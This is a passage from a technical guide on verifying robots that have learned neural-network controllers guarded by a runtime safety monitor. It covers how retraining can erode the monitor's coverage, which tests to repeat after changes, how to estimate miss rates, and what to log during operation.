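Terrosi and colleagues claim to prove only that the effect can happen, and they do not estimate how often it does. They studied one training run of an immature network that crashed every few kilometres, paired with a monitor that even at its best missed about a quarter of the crashes. Nobody appears to have published a replication with a mature car. Still, one example is enough to show that engineers writing a safety case cannot assume that a better controller makes a safer robot.

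The effect weakens some kinds of evidence more than others. The recoverability proof remains valid after retraining as long as its assumptions hold, but they don't hold at a glass door. A measured miss rate depends on the mix of dangers in the test, which the network determines, so retraining can change the rate.

This also casts doubt on a popular way to improve the network. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) turns a safety controller's interventions into new training data, to make the learned controller safer and takeovers rarer. Kuutti and colleagues similarly retrained their weak network on their cage's interventions. But this training data contains only dangers that the checker already catches. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether training on the monitor's alerts would reduce its coverage further, and leave the question open. The share of dangers caught would probably fall, though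 accidents would not necessarily increase.

Searching for failures without relying on the checker avoids that bias. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) calculates the states from which a camera-guided aircraft would leave its taxiing path, collects the images that led to those failures, and retrains the network on them. Retraining made the network safer and better at its task. The paper advises keeping training data from situations that the network already handles well, so that it does not get worse at them, and searching the retrained network for new failures.

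### What to recheck after a change

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that the builder has to assess the controller and the monitor together after every change to the learned part. They admit that this is far more work than assessing each separately. But not every test needs repeating, because each change undermines only some of the evidence.

| What changed | What to recheck |
|---|---|
| The learned controller | Accidents and false stops of the whole robot, the mix of unsafe proposals, the timing and format of its messages |
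| The robot's brakes, tyres, load or sensor positions | Delays, stopping distances, the set of recoverable states, handover and the full stop |
| The site, its floor, its lighting or the people in it | Every assumption about grip, movement and visibility, the ranking of safe states, false stops |
| The checker or one of its thresholds | All six tests and both error rates |

After retraining, the most useful comparison is to run the old and new networks through the same simulated scenarios, each with and without the cage. The builder should decide whether to use the new network based on accidents with the cage attached. If the new network has more of them, the builder can keep the old one, retrain again, or extend the cage, perhaps with an ultrasonic sensor.

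A good network makes this comparison slow. The safety case for the linen robot needed about 3,000 unsafe proposals to support its miss rate. A network that makes one every 1,000 hours would take three million hours to supply them. The builder can simulate heavier traffic or search for failures to collect them faster, but this changes the mix of dangers. If the tests give a separate miss rate *m*<sub>i</sub> for each kind of danger, and *q*<sub>i</sub> is the share of unsafe proposals of that kind in normal use, the overall share missed is

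*m* = Σ *q*<sub>i</sub> *m*<sub>i</sub>

In the glass-door example, *m*<sub>i</sub> is 50% for glass and zero for everything else, while *q*<sub>i</sub> for glass rises from 0.2% to 4%. The formula works only if each kind is narrow enough that its miss rate stays the same after retraining.

Automation makes it practical to repeat the tests. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Stress Testing Autonomous Systems* says that ASTAA supports regression testing, which means rerunning old tests to check whether a change has broken something that used to work. The F-16 team scheduled regression flights after changing the flight controls and avionics. A larger retrained network may delay a checker on the same computer, so every regression run should include the delay tests.

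A change in the surroundings can make false stops more common as well. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) considers shields calculated from a model of both the surroundings and the learned controller. If the model is wrong or out of date, the shield may intervene unnecessarily. The paper proposes observing the robot in use and recalculating the shield. Each new shield changes the checker, so a builder who wants to do this near people has to show that the procedure for calculating shields is safe, not just the first shield.

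### What to record in operation

A log lets the builder find out whether the two error rates and the assumptions still hold. For each intervention, the robot should record:

- the time, and the versions of the network, the checker and its settings
- the command the network sent, the command the motors received, and the limit that caused the difference
- the sensor data from several seconds before and after
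- whether the fallback reached the intended safe state, and how long it took
- who restarted the robot and why

The robot should also record every self-test, bypass and change of threshold, as well as its operating hours, which the builder needs to calculate how often it stops. If operators at one site switch off a sensor twice a week, the builder has a problem with false stops there, regardless of the test results. The builder can also measure braking strength during each normal stop and compare it with the value in the envelope.

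Hutchison and colleagues recommend logs that software can read and replay. Replaying an intervention in a simulator without the cage can show whether the robot would have hit anything, and so whether the stop was unnecessary. They also advise that components report their errors and not restart silently. A fail-silent component can still report errors if it sends them only to the log.

Fixing every logged failure may improve the network less than the builder expects. Koopman compares two cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once in a million miles. The first has 100 possible surprises. After a billion miles it has met each one about ten times, and its builder may have fixed them all. The second has 100,000 possible surprises. After a billion miles it has met only about 1% of them, and fixing those extends the distance between surprises to just 1.01 million miles.

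Missed dangers are the hardest events to log, because the cage does not respond to them. The builder has to look for them in contact sensor data, injury reports and complaints from people the robot nearly hit. A slower and more powerful perception system can also search the recorded data overnight for people the checker's sensors did not detect. A robot that saves data only around the cage's interventions would lose this evidence, so it should also save random samples of ordinary operation.
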